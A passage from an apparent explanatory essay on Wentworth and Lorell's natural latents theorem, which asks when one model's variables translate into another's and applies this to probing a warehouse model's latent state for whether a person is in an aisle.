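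- Mediation: once the variable is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the variable, and so does X₂ alone.

Let Λ be a redundant variable in one model, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and let M be a mediating variable in the other. Given M, the images X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. Λ is therefore constant given M, which means that Λ is a function of M. If both variables are natural, each is a function of the other. Wentworth and Lorell show that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient for a guaranteed translation.

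This improves on hoping that a learned model happens to contain human concepts. Suppose two cameras each show clearly whether a person is in the aisle, and the latent state mediates between their images. Then, except in cases of probability zero, no latent state is compatible with both an occupied aisle and an empty one, so a perfect probe for occupancy must exist.

The guarantee's conditions are hard to meet, though. To satisfy the mediation condition, the latent state must contain everything the two images have in common, including the lighting and the boxes on the shelves, and an encoder trained to predict its own next state may drop some of that. "Person in the aisle" isn't a natural latent for whole images, because two images of an empty aisle still share their lighting. It could satisfy only the redundancy condition.

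Redundancy also fails in the dangerous cases. Suppose the verdicts f₁ and f₂ disagree about one aisle in 1,000. If the latent state mediates, the best possible probe for the first camera's verdict has an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000. But if that camera shows a person in only 2 per cent of aisles, all of those errors could be misses, and the probe would miss 5 per cent of the people the camera shows. Disagreement between the cameras at least makes such cases detectable. A worker whom neither camera can see causes no disagreement, so the theorem guarantees a translation only of the variable that both cameras determine, "a person is visible", and not of "a person is present".

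Wentworth and Lorell note that people who want to communicate still have to do "the hard work" of finding out which words refer to which latents. For the warehouse developers, that would mean finding the function from the latent state to "person in the aisle". The theorem shows that this function exists when the theorem's conditions hold, but doesn't identify it. The obvious way to find it is to fit a classifier to labelled examples.
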